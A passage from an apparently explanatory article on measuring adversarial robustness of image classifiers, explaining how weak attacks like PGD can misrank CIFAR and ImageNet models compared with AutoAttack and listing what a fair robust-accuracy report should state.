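| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (EDM) | 44.93% | 37.9–44.9% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (TRADES) | 40.22% | 33.2–40.2% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 31.9–38.9% |

1,000 steps of PGD alone are not enough to rank any two of the three CIFAR-10 models, because the models differ by at most 2.96 points. On CIFAR-100, they are enough to rank only two of the six pairs, placing the WideResNet above both the TRADES version and the XCiT-L12. The other four pairs differ by six points or less. PGD's rankings of the unresolved pairs on both datasets may still be correct.

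The five ImageNet models are further apart. Their accuracies under PGD were 67.52%, 59.27%, 58.15%, 55.03% and 42.70%, all more than one point apart. AutoAttack would therefore rank them in the same order if its accuracy were within a point of PGD's for every model. For one model the gap is larger, and the paper doesn't identify which. If it is the first model, its eight-point lead could be partly or wholly an artefact of using PGD.

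The gap can be much larger than seven points. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. Cross-entropy PGD with a step of ε/4 left four of them with higher accuracy than Carmon and colleagues' network. AutoAttack reversed all four comparisons, leaving Carmon and colleagues' network with 59.53% and the other four with at most 36.64%. The model that ranked first under PGD, with 85.73%, ranked last under AutoAttack, with 0%.

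A ranking is more reliable among models with the same architecture and similar training, because an attack is more likely to miss a similar share of each model's errors. The evaluator can test whether it does by running the previous section's checks on randomly chosen survivors.

### What a fair report states

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the measurement and to judge how much the attack may have missed:

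- The exact model, its clean accuracy, the norm and radius, and which test images the evaluator used.
- The loss, step rule, planned number of iterations, starting points and any target classes. "PGD-20" alone leaves most of these open.
- The library and its version, and whether the code records the first failure or checks only the final point.
- Forward and backward passes per surviving image, and the average over all images. Tuning belongs in a separate figure, because an evaluator may be able to spread it over many models.

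A claim that one attack beats another also needs results at several budgets to show whether their curves cross. Each budget needs a new run if the attack's schedule requires it. The baseline should get as much tuning as the new attack, but the shortened baselines for Spiking-PGD got less. The baseline should also reproduce a published figure on at least one public model, which would have exposed the problem with the 69.35% result for APGD.

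For a claim about models, the report should give the sampling error and the results of a second attack on each model's survivors. It should also describe each accuracy as an upper bound. A complete statement can be short, as in this invented example:

> Robust accuracy is at most 52.4% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (ℓ∞, 8/255). We used PGD-20 with the margin loss, a step of 2/255 and one uniform random start, and recorded each image's first failure. Each surviving image took 40 passes. PGD-200 then broke 6 of 100 randomly chosen surviving images.

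The last sentence implies that PGD-20 overstated accuracy by about three points. A two-point lead over another model would mean little unless the same check had been run on that model too.
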